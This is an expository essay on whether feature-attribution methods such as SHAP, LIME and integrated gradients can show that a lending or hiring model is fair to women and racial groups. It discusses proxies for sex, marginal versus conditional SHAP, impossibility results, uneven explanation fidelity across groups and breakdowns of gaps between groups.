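One model selects everyone who scores 60 or more, but a woman needs an ability of 70 to score 60. The other model adds 10 points to each woman's score before applying the same cutoff.

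| | Ignores sex | Adds 10 points for women |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 40% | 40% |
| Women selected | 30% | 40% |
| Qualified men selected | 100% | 100% |
| Qualified women selected | 75% | 100% |
| Attribution to sex | 0 | +5 for women, −5 for men |

The 5 is the weight of sex (10 points) times the difference between the applicant's value for sex and the average (one half, if half the applicants are women). This calculation assumes that sex and test scores are independent, which is not quite true here.

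A regulator who compared attributions would approve the first model, while one who compared outcomes would approve the second. The second model is also more accurate, because it selects every qualified applicant and nobody else. Unlike in the loan example, where sex added nothing to what the bank already knew about repayment, sex here indicates how wrong the test score is.

This artificial example illustrates a real problem. Deck and colleagues point out that college entrance tests can underrate students who cannot afford coaching or resits. They conclude that low importance for a sensitive attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness.

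Many techniques for equalising outcomes use the sensitive attribute explicitly, including the one that Hardt and colleagues proposed along with equal opportunity. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* that an importance of zero for that attribute "might even be alarming rather than reassuring" if a developer says that the model includes such a correction. Either the correction is missing or the explanation has failed to detect it.

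The explanation can be wrong. Dai and colleagues describe a model that approves members of one group when an input exceeds 5 and members of the other when it exceeds 6. If the groups are the same size, a simple approximation will put the cut-off at about 5.5, which is wrong for both groups. When the researchers made one group 27% of the population and ran LIME, LIME estimated a cut-off close to the majority's, so the explanation was less accurate for the minority.

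### What a zero attribution establishes

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) offer a precise way to distinguish these cases. They show that common measures of fairness correspond to different definitions of an irrelevant input.

| Measure | What it requires | Kind of irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions are independent of sex | Statistical |
| Equalised odds | Decisions are independent of sex among repayers, and also among defaulters | Conditional statistical |
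| Equal opportunity | Decisions are independent of sex among repayers | Conditional statistical |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar outputs | Local functional |
| Counterfactual fairness | Intervening on sex, with all its knock-on effects, leaves the decisions the same | Causal |

The strongest functional condition is that the model $f$ never depends on sex at all. In symbols, there is some function $g$ of the other inputs such that

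$$f(x, a) = g(x)$$

for every possible combination of other inputs $x$ and sex $a$. The loan model that looks only at full-time work meets this condition and still fails the first three measures in the table. It would probably fail counterfactual fairness too, if being a woman affects a person's chance of working full time.

Even when an attribute's Shapley value is zero, the model's output may still depend on it, because the Shapley value averages contributions that can cancel. Suppose a bank's average approval probability is 0.50 and a woman with a high income gets 0.70. The expected probability is 0.40 given only her sex and 0.60 given only her income. Adding sex before income lowers the expected probability by 0.10, and adding it after income raises it by 0.10, so the Shapley value of sex is zero. But if half the people with her income are men, a man with the same income would get 0.50.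 Raskutti and colleagues claim only that the method allows such cancellation, not that it is common in practice.

They also give an example that makes functional dependence itself look like a fragile basis for judging a model. Suppose that a bank's form asks for both sex and title, and that every man is "Mr" and every woman is "Ms". If the bank codes both answers as 0 or 1, these two formulas give the same result for every real applicant:

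$$f_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sex} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{title} \qquad\qquad f_2 = \text{title}$$

The first model depends on sex and the second does not, but they would treat people differently only if an applicant had an unexpected combination of sex and title. Choosing the second model for its lower attribution to sex would otherwise change nothing for any applicant.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that if the attributions for all the inputs, not only the sensitive one, together have the same distribution in every group, then the predictions do too, so the model satisfies demographic parity. This is because each prediction is a constant plus the sum of its attributions. The full-time rule does not meet this condition, since 80% of men but only 40% of women get the positive attribution for full-time work.

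Two groups can have quite different attributions that add up to the same predictions. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), which studies medical images, measures how much of the difference in attributions cancels out when they are added up. It treats this cancellation as a diagnostic rather than a measure of fairness, because low cancellation is a good sign only when the differences in outputs and attributions are also small.

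### Why reliance can be wrong whatever the outcomes

Someone who cares about process fairness could accept all these examples and still object to adding 10 points to women's scores. In the example, a man who scores 58 and loses out to a woman who scores 52 has no good complaint, because her true ability is 62. But real tests don't err by the same amount for every woman.

Suppose instead that the test underrates half the women by 20 points and scores the other half correctly. The average error is still 10 points, and the employer still selects 40% of women after adding 10 points to each woman's score. But it now selects correctly scored women with an ability of only 50, while rejecting men with an ability of 59. It also still rejects a quarter of the qualified women whom the test underrated. The selection rates are equal, but some people are selected or rejected only because the employer treated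 them as average members of their sex.

There is also a practical argument for a rule against using an applicant's sex. The employer in the example knows the size and direction of the error, but a real employer would have to estimate them from imperfect records of job performance. An employer who wrongly believed that tests underrate men could use the same reasoning to add points to men's scores. A ban would prevent bad corrections like this one, though it would also prevent some good ones, and a regulator can check compliance without knowing anyone's true ability.

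In America, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended, makes an employment practice unlawful if sex was "a motivating factor", even when other factors also played a part. In 1991 Congress also banned employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer therefore could not legally use the model that adds 10 points for women, even though it makes no mistakes in the original example.

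In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The city feared a lawsuit for disparate impact. The Court held that this fear did not justify a decision based on race without strong evidence that the city would have been liable.

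A large attribution to sex is relevant evidence for a regulator enforcing rules like these, even if the employer selects men and women at the same rate. This is the best argument for choosing models by their explanations.

But this defence doesn't justify clearing a model because its attribution is zero, even if a large attribution can count against it. Redlining was a wrongful process even when banks used neighbourhood and never recorded race. Grabowicz and colleagues note that the legal test for a proxy is whether there is a business necessity for using it. They add that this test is difficult to apply to machine learning, because a company could claim a business necessity for any input that improves accuracy. Someone has to judge whether, for instance, not working full-time is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

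Some researchers want a model to meet both kinds of standard. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) adds a training constraint so that a model's explanations do not vary with group membership among people with the same true outcome. The comparison then depends on true outcomes, as it does in measures such as equal opportunity, and not only on the sensitive attribute.

### Whether it makes sense to change only a person's sex

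The test for functional dependence assumes that an analyst can change the value for sex and leave everything else as it was. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this assumption is based on a misunderstanding of what sex is as a social category.

The main case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But within departments, women were admitted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher rate. Women had applied more often to departments with few places relative to the number of applicants. A standard causal analysis treats sex as affecting admission through two separate paths, one direct and one through the choice of department. The analyst holds department fixed, changes sex, and interprets any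 remaining difference in admission as direct discrimination.

This analysis requires *modularity*, the assumption that an analyst can change one path without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means in society. They compare sex to being Catholic. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but Mass, the Pope and the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism would have without them. The two argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of the social meaning of sex, so an analyst who holds it fixed is no longer studying sex as it exists in our world.

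Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also ask why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. Rejecting an applicant for having attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks what makes sex discrimination so serious, because earlobes do not affect how people are educated, which careers others expect of them or who defers to whom. If the wrong depends on those wider patterns, a test that excludes them leaves out the reason for concern. They conclude that the distinction between acting on sex itself and acting on its social meaning has little moral justification. They do not conclude that every decision that acts on sex is wrong, which would need a further moral argument.

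*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends this criticism to explanations. It reviews work in philosophy and the social sciences and concludes that categories such as race often cannot be changed in the way a counterfactual requires.

Grabowicz and colleagues draw a different lesson from Berkeley. They use department choice as an example of an input that is fair to use even though gender influences it, partly because people tend to see voluntary choices as a fair basis for decisions. The disagreement is about how far department choice, or full-time work, should count as a free choice. If women work fewer hours because others expect them to look after children, then on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view a bank that refuses part-time workers may be discriminating by sex, even though sex is not an input to its model.

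The test is still useful despite this argument. A model is a mathematical function, so an analyst can change the entry for sex in a record and observe a definite result, whatever sex is in society. If a refusal becomes an approval, the bank has to explain why it treats two otherwise identical records differently. The argument is a stronger objection when the decision stays the same, because that result shows only that the model does not use one entry in the record.

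## How the choice of method and the form of the data change the attribution

Two honest analysts can explain the same prediction and attribute different amounts of influence to sex, because the attribution depends not only on the model but also on how they fill in missing inputs, which output they explain, and how they code characteristics such as age and race. This weakens the argument for choosing between models by their explanations, which assumes that attributions reveal what a model relies on.

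### Two ways to fill in missing inputs

A Shapley value depends on $v(S)$, the expected output given only the inputs in $S$, but a model cannot run on half a record, so the software has to fill in the rest. Suppose it knows an applicant's income but not her occupation. *Marginal* SHAP draws occupations from all applicants, whatever their income. *Conditional* SHAP draws them only from applicants with the same income. If $f$ is the model, $x$ is this applicant's record, $X$ is a random applicant's record and $\bar{S}$ is the set of missing inputs, then:

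$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. Income and sex were independent in the bank example, but a proxy for sex is by definition related to sex.

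An analyst who reports using SHAP may have used either the conditional or the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP, their method for models of any kind, assumes that the inputs are independent, so in practice it calculates something close to the marginal version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) documents this mismatch. It also lists both a conditional and an interventional form of TreeSHAP, a faster method for models built from decision trees.

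### A model that uses a copy of sex

Consider again the bank form on which every man is "Mr" and every woman is "Ms". Half the applicants are men. The model uses only the title, and gives an approval probability of 0.80 to "Mr" and 0.40 to "Ms". Here are the calculations for a male applicant:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, knowing nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Knowing only that he is a man | 0.60 | 0.80 |
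| Knowing only that his title is "Mr" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Knowing both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attribution to sex | 0 | 0.10 |
| Attribution to title | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Marginal SHAP keeps his sex fixed but draws titles from everyone, so half of the resulting records have the title "Ms" and the expected output stays at 0.60. Sex therefore gets an attribution of zero. Conditional SHAP draws titles only from people of his sex, who all share his title, so knowing either his sex or his title raises the expected output to 0.80. Whichever input is added first gets the whole 0.20 increase, and averaging over both orders gives each input 0.10.

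The equal split follows from the symmetry axiom, which requires equal credit for inputs that are equally informative about the prediction. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) relaxes this axiom so that causes can be added before their effects. If sex determines title, sex gets the full 0.20 and title gets nothing. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead separates an input's direct effect from its indirect effect through other inputs, and any credit for sex in this example would be indirect. Both approaches require a view about what sex causes, which is what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute.

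Conditional SHAP can make proxies harder to find because it splits the attribution among inputs that carry the same information. If ten inputs, including sex itself, each reveal sex exactly, each gets a tenth of the 0.20 attribution. The attribution to sex is then only 0.02, although men still get 0.80 and women 0.40.

Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could give different results, depending on whether the auditor counts a copy of an input as a separate input. Their formulas show that this choice also affects unrelated inputs. In the earlier two-input example, income got 0.225 and sex got 0.075. If the auditor adds title as a third input and uses conditional SHAP, income gets 0.233, and sex and title get 0.033 each. The attribution to sex falls by more than half, although the applicant's approval probability does not change.

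### Which question each version answers

Marginal SHAP shows whether the model's output responds to an input, which is functional dependence. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the theory of causation to argue that the marginal method is the right way to drop an input. They think SHAP's theoretical justification is mistaken, but that parts of the software are right because the software approximates conditional expectations with marginal ones. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) objects that conditional SHAP can give credit to inputs that a model ignores. In its diabetes example, a linear model ignored seven of the ten variables, so any credit for those seven would be misleading.

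Conditional SHAP measures how much information an input gives about the output, including through other inputs, so it is closer to statistical dependence. Kumar and colleagues cite Philip Adler and colleagues as supporting this view of influence because it can help identify an undesirable proxy, as in redlining.

Lundberg and Lee later co-wrote *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which defends both versions and argues that the choice depends on the application. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. Body mass index was not an input, so marginal SHAP gave it no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it is related to the inputs. They suggest that conditional SHAP could similarly expose a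 model's hidden dependence on an excluded sensitive attribute, though they note that a correlation analysis could do this too.

One study recommends marginal SHAP for explaining loan decisions. Using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, the researchers ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, because conditional SHAP can give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use, and changing those cannot help the applicant. But in a simulation where 40 out of 1,000 genes determined the response to a cancer drug, conditional SHAP found more of the 40, which is what a biologist would care about.

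A policy maker worried about proxies could therefore learn something from both versions. But conditional SHAP is a poor substitute for comparing outcomes directly. In the example with titles, the conditional attribution to sex is only 0.10, while the gap between men and women is 0.40, which anyone with the model's outputs can calculate. The choice between the two versions remains controversial, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which ran its own test for unequal treatment with both on four prediction tasks.

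### Objections to Shapley attributions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Conditional SHAP requires a model of how every combination of inputs relates to the others. Marginal SHAP avoids this by running the model on records that could not exist, such as a man whose title is "Ms". The model never saw such a person in training, so its output for him may be arbitrary, but it still affects the explanations for real applicants. (A developer could exploit this to hide discrimination, but it is also a problem when nobody is trying to.)

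Other objections to Shapley values apply even when the inputs are independent. The Shapley value is unique partly because of an axiom called additivity, which requires the attributions for the sum of two games to equal the sum of their attributions. This suits models that add separate effects, but not models that multiply them. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs that each average zero. For someone with values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets an attribution of 0.5, even though increasing the 10 by one would raise the output by only 0.1 and increasing the 0.1 by one would raise it by 10.

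A positive attribution also does not mean that a higher value of the feature would raise the score. In another of their examples, the model's score is $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0, and someone with $x=1$ has the highest possible score of 2, so the attribution to $x$ is +2. But any change to $x$ would lower that person's score.

Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two versions is not a critical flaw, since each is meaningful in the right context. This answers the complaint about having to choose between them well, but it doesn't address impossible records or models that multiply their inputs.

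*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. In its example, a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will do. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts none for those who don't study arts, four for arts students from non-urban households, and seven for arts students from urban households.

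Consider an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Her honours status guarantees a prediction of one activity, whatever her household or subject. The article compares this model with another that differs only in its predictions for arts students without honours, which are two and three instead of four and seven. These are her Shapley values:

| Input | Arts predictions of 4 and 7 | Arts predictions of 2 and 3 |
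|---|---|---|
| Honours status | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies sciences | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Honours status gets zero in the left-hand column because the calculation also averages over students without honours, and the positive and negative contributions happen to cancel.

SHAP explains why the prediction is 1 when the average is 1.42, but it does not show what guarantees a prediction of 1. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it does not help someone who is looking for discrimination. If the input were sex instead of honours status, sex would have an attribution of zero even though only a change of sex could alter this person's prediction.

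The example assumes that every combination of inputs is equally common, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. The article also checked every function of four yes-or-no inputs for several kinds of misleading score. The most common kind occurred in more than 99% of the functions, and another occurred in 1.9%. No function had the pattern in the college example, where every relevant input gets a score of zero and every irrelevant input gets a nonzero score.

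### What attributions reveal about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether we can use attributions to predict what would happen if one input changed. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline. If a model only adds up a separate effect for each input, a *linear* method gives each input the attribution that its effect would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

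The theorem says that if a model can be flexible enough, as most neural networks are, no test based only on these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Suppose the test is supposed to detect whether the output responds to age. Its sensitivity is the rate at which it correctly identifies models that respond, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly clears models that do not. In the worst case,

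$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and tossing a coin would do equally well.

If a model's only input is income, and an applicant's approval probability is 0.70 while the average is 0.50, completeness requires attributing the difference of 0.20 to her income. But the average depends on applicants whose incomes may be far from hers, so the attribution doesn't show whether her approval probability would rise, fall or stay the same if she earned slightly more.

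Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tried to infer from attributions whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. With SHAP and integrated gradients, their inferences were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

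These results do not apply to every model or input. Most attribution methods work for linear models, which may help explain why marginal SHAP did well on the LendingClub data, where the model was a logistic regression. The theorem also concerns inputs with many possible values, such as age and income, and the experiments left out categorical inputs. For a two-valued input such as sex, changing the entry once is enough to test whether the output depends on it. For inputs with many values, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly, although this can take a lot of computation. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms.

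### How the coding of inputs and outputs matters

Integrated gradients, like DeepLIFT, depends on a reference input. Sarpong and Commey list a record of all zeros as a common choice. An input with the same value as the reference gets an attribution of zero, because there is no difference to explain. If a bank used the all-zeros reference and coded men as 0 and women as 1, sex would get an attribution of zero for every man, even if the model strongly favoured men. If the bank swapped the codes, sex would get zero for every woman instead.

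The way an analyst groups ages and races also changes the attributions. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used two datasets from 2018 census survey data for Virginia, one with 46,144 records for predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 and one with 25,524 for predicting whether someone had public health insurance. They replaced exact ages in the income data with age bands and trained a new model for each set of bands. With fewer bands, the attributions to age were smaller and age was the most important input for fewer people. Age's rank among the inputs changed by as many as 20 places for some people. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

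In models with only two racial categories, one race and everyone else, the average attribution to race was always lower than in models with separate categories for White, Black, Asian and other people. When the two categories were Asian and everyone else, race was the most important input for far fewer people than with four categories, but its average attribution for those people was higher. A low average can therefore hide a large effect on a small number of people.

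These changes don't necessarily mean that the explanations were wrong, because a model that sees only age bands has less information about age and may really rely on it less. A better test of the explanations is to keep the model fixed, which Hwang and colleagues also did. They replaced one person's age with the median age in one of 12 bands. The attribution to age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age went from the most important input to the fifth.

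Putting White and Black people in one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero, even though the model for health insurance stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White was a strong signal and that merging the categories diluted it. A dishonest vendor could choose categories to make race look unimportant, but analysts also often merge racial groups because some have few people in the data.

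The choice of output can even change the sign of an attribution. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) studies logistic regression and a similar model called probit. Both calculate a raw score, convert it to a probability, and can then turn that into a yes-or-no decision. If an applicant is exactly average on both inputs of a probit model, neither input moves the raw score away from its average, so both get an attribution of zero for the score. But learning that an input is average also removes uncertainty, which can change the expected probability. In one case covered by the paper's formulas, the two inputs get attributions of 0.14 and 0.05 for the probability, and 0.24 and 0.09 for the decision.

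That case has an average raw score of 1, a cut-off of 0, and inputs whose effects on the score have standard deviations of 2 and 1. An applicant slightly below average on an input would get a negative attribution for the raw score and a positive one for the probability.

### Disagreement between methods

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices like these, and conclude that every method relies on assumptions. They cite a study in which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the inputs identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes attributions also reports the assumptions behind them.

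They also argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods satisfy different axioms. This is plausible for the question of how to divide credit between sex and title. But there is a correct answer to whether changing an applicant's recorded sex would change the decision, and an auditor can use it to check an attribution. Reporting the assumptions would at least let a regulator see whether two developers had used the same method, reference and categories before comparing their numbers.

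### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

The same method can explain a model more accurately for some people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured *fidelity*, how closely an explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets. They then applied LIME, SHAP and two methods that approximate the whole model, one with a small decision tree and the other by adding up a separate curve for each input.

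These are the average differences in LIME's fidelity between groups, in percentage points:

| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

For the neural network that predicted bar exam results, the fidelity of the explanations for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. Methods that approximate the whole model had shortfalls of up to 13.5 points. The group with the least accurate explanations was not always the smallest.

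SHAP had no gap when it used all the inputs, because its attributions have to add up to the model's output. Its fidelity on this measure is therefore perfect even if it divides the total among the inputs misleadingly. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer inputs, as analysts often do to make them easier to read.

Differences in fidelity between groups can make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the explanation's demographic parity gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. Suppose a model approves 56% of men and 44% of women, but the explanation predicts approval for 56% of men and 49% of women. The explanation's average error is zero for men and 5 points for women, so it shows a gap of 7 points when the model's gap is 12.

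Training methods designed to protect the worst-served group reduced the differences in fidelity between groups in some cases but did not eliminate them. Making the model itself fairer helped more in one case, where the fidelity gap for the decision tree that approximated the bar exam model fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, although the bar exam model also became less accurate overall.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulations to look for the causes of such gaps in LIME. The gap was up to 1.6 points when the training data included few people from the disadvantaged group. Leaving out an input that affected the outcome had a similar effect. The gap reached about 4.5 points when the training data covered only part of the disadvantaged group's range on an important input.

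The largest gaps arose when the same input predicted different outcomes in different groups. In the most extreme simulation, the gap was 5.9 points for a neural network that had the sensitive attribute as an input and 27.6 points for one that did not. But including the attribute increased the gap in simulations where it did not directly affect the outcome, so neither including nor deleting it always narrows the gap. Gaps in real data may be smaller than in the extreme simulation. When Mhasawade and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of men and women from a standard income dataset, the gaps were between 4.6 and 7.8 points.

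## Explanations that break down a gap between groups

A regulator may know that a model approves more men than women and which inputs influence its predictions, but not how much each input contributes to the gap. A *fairness breakdown* divides the gap among the inputs. For example, if men's average approval probability is 12 points higher than women's, the breakdown might attribute 8 points to marital status and 4 to income. This addresses the objection that ordinary attributions explain predictions, not unfairness. But it doesn't show why the groups differ on those inputs or what anyone should do about it.

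### Dividing the gap among the inputs

Begley and colleagues begin with the model's output $f(x)$, such as an approval probability, and multiply it by a weight that depends on the person's sex $a$, which is 0 for men and 1 for women:

$$g_a(x) = f(x)\cdot\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of applicants of that sex. If half the applicants are men, the weight is +2 for every man and −2 for every woman. The average of $g$ over all applicants is then the average approval probability for men minus that for women.

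The next steps are the same as in marginal SHAP, with $g$ in place of the model's output. The weight always follows the applicant's real sex, even when the calculation replaces the entry for sex. An input's contribution $\Phi_i$ to the gap is the average of its Shapley values over all applicants, and the contributions add up to the gap:

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = E[f(X) \mid \text{men}] - E[f(X) \mid \text{women}]$$

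Nothing is left over. When no inputs are known, every applicant has the same expected output, so the weights for men and women cancel.

Ordinary SHAP values give the same numbers more simply. An applicant's weight stays the same whichever inputs have joined, so it only multiplies that applicant's SHAP values. An input's contribution to the gap is therefore its average SHAP value among men minus its average among women.

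Suppose a bank's model starts from an approval probability of 0.20, adds 0.40 if the applicant is married and 0.20 if the applicant has a high income. Half the applicants are men. Of the men, 60% are married and 50% have high incomes, compared with 40% and 30% of the women.

| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all applicants | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Average attribution to marital status | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
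| Average attribution to income | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Average approval probability | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The model does not use sex, but the breakdown still accounts for the whole gap.

The method also works for equal opportunity. The analyst averages only over people who would repay, and $p(a)$ becomes the share of each sex among them. Another version compares men and women with the same values of *resolving variables*, characteristics that the policy maker accepts as a fair reason for different treatment. The policy maker has to choose these variables before the calculation starts. If income is one of them, a gap that comes only from differences in income does not count as unfair.

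### A network that stopped using sex

Begley and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, American census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a neural network on 12 inputs, including sex, marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife). Then they trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched the entry for sex.

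The penalty removed the network's functional dependence on sex almost completely. But the new network made the same prediction as the original on more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The breakdown showed that the gap persisted because the contributions of marital status and relationship rose as the contribution of sex went to zero.

Begley and colleagues argue that a developer cannot hide unfairness from this kind of explanation by manipulating individual contributions, because the contributions have to add up to the gap. Such manipulation cannot hide the total gap, but a regulator could calculate that from the network's outputs without Shapley values. The breakdown's extra information is in the individual contributions, and in this test they moved from sex to its proxies while the network's behaviour barely changed. A regulator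 who looked only at the contribution of sex would have been misled as badly as by an ordinary attribution.

In another experiment, a second network was trained to correct the first one's outputs so that men and women would get similar predictions. In the corrected model, the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other inputs. Marital status can therefore make a large contribution even when there is almost no gap between men and women.

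### A simulated lender

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, uses the same difference between average attributions. Its example is a simulated lender with 10,000 customers, about half of them women. Four hidden factors, such as income stability and spending restraint, determine who defaults. The lender sees only job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments, and trains a model on them to predict default.

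In this simulation, men and women are equally likely to default, so any gap in predicted risk must come from an error. The tutorial introduces errors one or two at a time and checks whether the breakdown reveals them.

| Simulation | Gap in predicted risk | Inputs that account for it |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | None | None |
| Records understate women's incomes | Women seem riskier | Reported income |
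| Records omit some of women's late payments | Women seem safer | Late payments |
| Training data omit some of women's defaults | None | None |
| As above, with a purchase score related to sex | Women seem safer | Purchase score |
| As above, and records understate women's job history | None | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |

The missing defaults have no effect at first because none of the four inputs is related to sex, so the model cannot learn that women have fewer recorded defaults. Once the lender adds a score for purchases of a certain brand, which is related to sex, the model can use it to reproduce the error. The breakdown then assigns the gap to the purchase score, although the score is accurate and the mistake is in the default records.

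The last simulation is good evidence that a breakdown can reveal errors that the total gap does not. The two errors cancel on average, so a test of demographic parity finds no gap, but a woman who has not shopped at that brand still gets a worse score than she should.

To find out whether an error is in the inputs or in the default records, the tutorial adds sex as an input. The purchase score's entire contribution moves to sex, while job history's contribution stays the same. This suggests that the error behind the purchase score's contribution was in the default records, and the other error was in the job histories. But the test works because the simulation rules out a real difference in default rates. If women did default less often, that difference would also appear as a contribution from sex, just as the missing records did.

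The SHAP documentation states that if the true outcomes differ between groups, someone has to decide which sources of the gap are valid. The breakdown also looks the same whether the records understate women's incomes or women really earn less. In the first case, the lender should correct the records, which would make the model more accurate and more equal. In the second, the lender has to decide how to treat a real difference. To find out which case applies, a regulator has to check the reported incomes against another source, such as tax records.

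### Gaps that averages miss

A breakdown of the gap in average scores between men and women can be zero for every input even when the two groups get very different decisions. Suppose a lending model starts at 0.50, then adds 0.10 for each of two inputs that is in the applicant's favour and subtracts 0.10 for each that is against. Half the men have both inputs in their favour and half have both against them, so men score either 0.70 or 0.30. Every woman has one input in her favour and one against her, with the two combinations equally common, so women all score 0.50. The average attribution of each input is zero in both groups, but if the cut-off is 0.65, half the men get loans and none of the women do.

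Comparing the full range of attributions for each input would not help, because each input adds 0.10 for half of each group and subtracts 0.10 for the other half. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) proves that, in general, passing a check on each input separately is neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity. Comparing all the attributions together, as described earlier, would reveal the difference. If the policy maker cares about decisions, a simpler precaution is to break down the yes-or-no decisions instead of the scores.

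Other methods assign the gap to something other than inputs. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, review several of them:

- Some methods look for the training records whose removal would reduce unfairness the most. This is useful when the suspected problem is bad data.
- Others compare the groups' *burden*, which is how much the rejected members of each group would have to change on average to be accepted.
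- One method divides the gap among causal paths from the sensitive attribute to the decision, because a division among inputs ignores how the inputs affect one another.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains individual discrimination rather than a gap between groups. Its tool, Remi, pairs each person with a copy that has a different value for the protected attribute. It also changes whatever must change with that attribute, so switching a man's sex also turns "husband" into "wife". Remi then searches for simple rules that describe when the two members of a pair get different decisions.

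In a simulated hiring program where ethnicity affected the rank of an applicant's college, 2,250 of 30,000 applicants would have got a different decision if their ethnicity had been different. Remi's 97 rules covered 98% of these 2,250. One rule described applicants with mid-ranking colleges and 12 to 15 years of experience. A company could send applicants like these to a human reviewer, a more specific response than it could base on an average contribution. On neural networks, using the rules to block or change decisions reduced individual discrimination by 40% to 70%.

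### The same input under another measure

The result of a breakdown depends on which measure of fairness the analyst chose. In the earlier loan example where equalised odds held exactly, a breakdown of demographic parity would have divided a 12-point gap among the inputs, but there was no gap in equal opportunity to break down.

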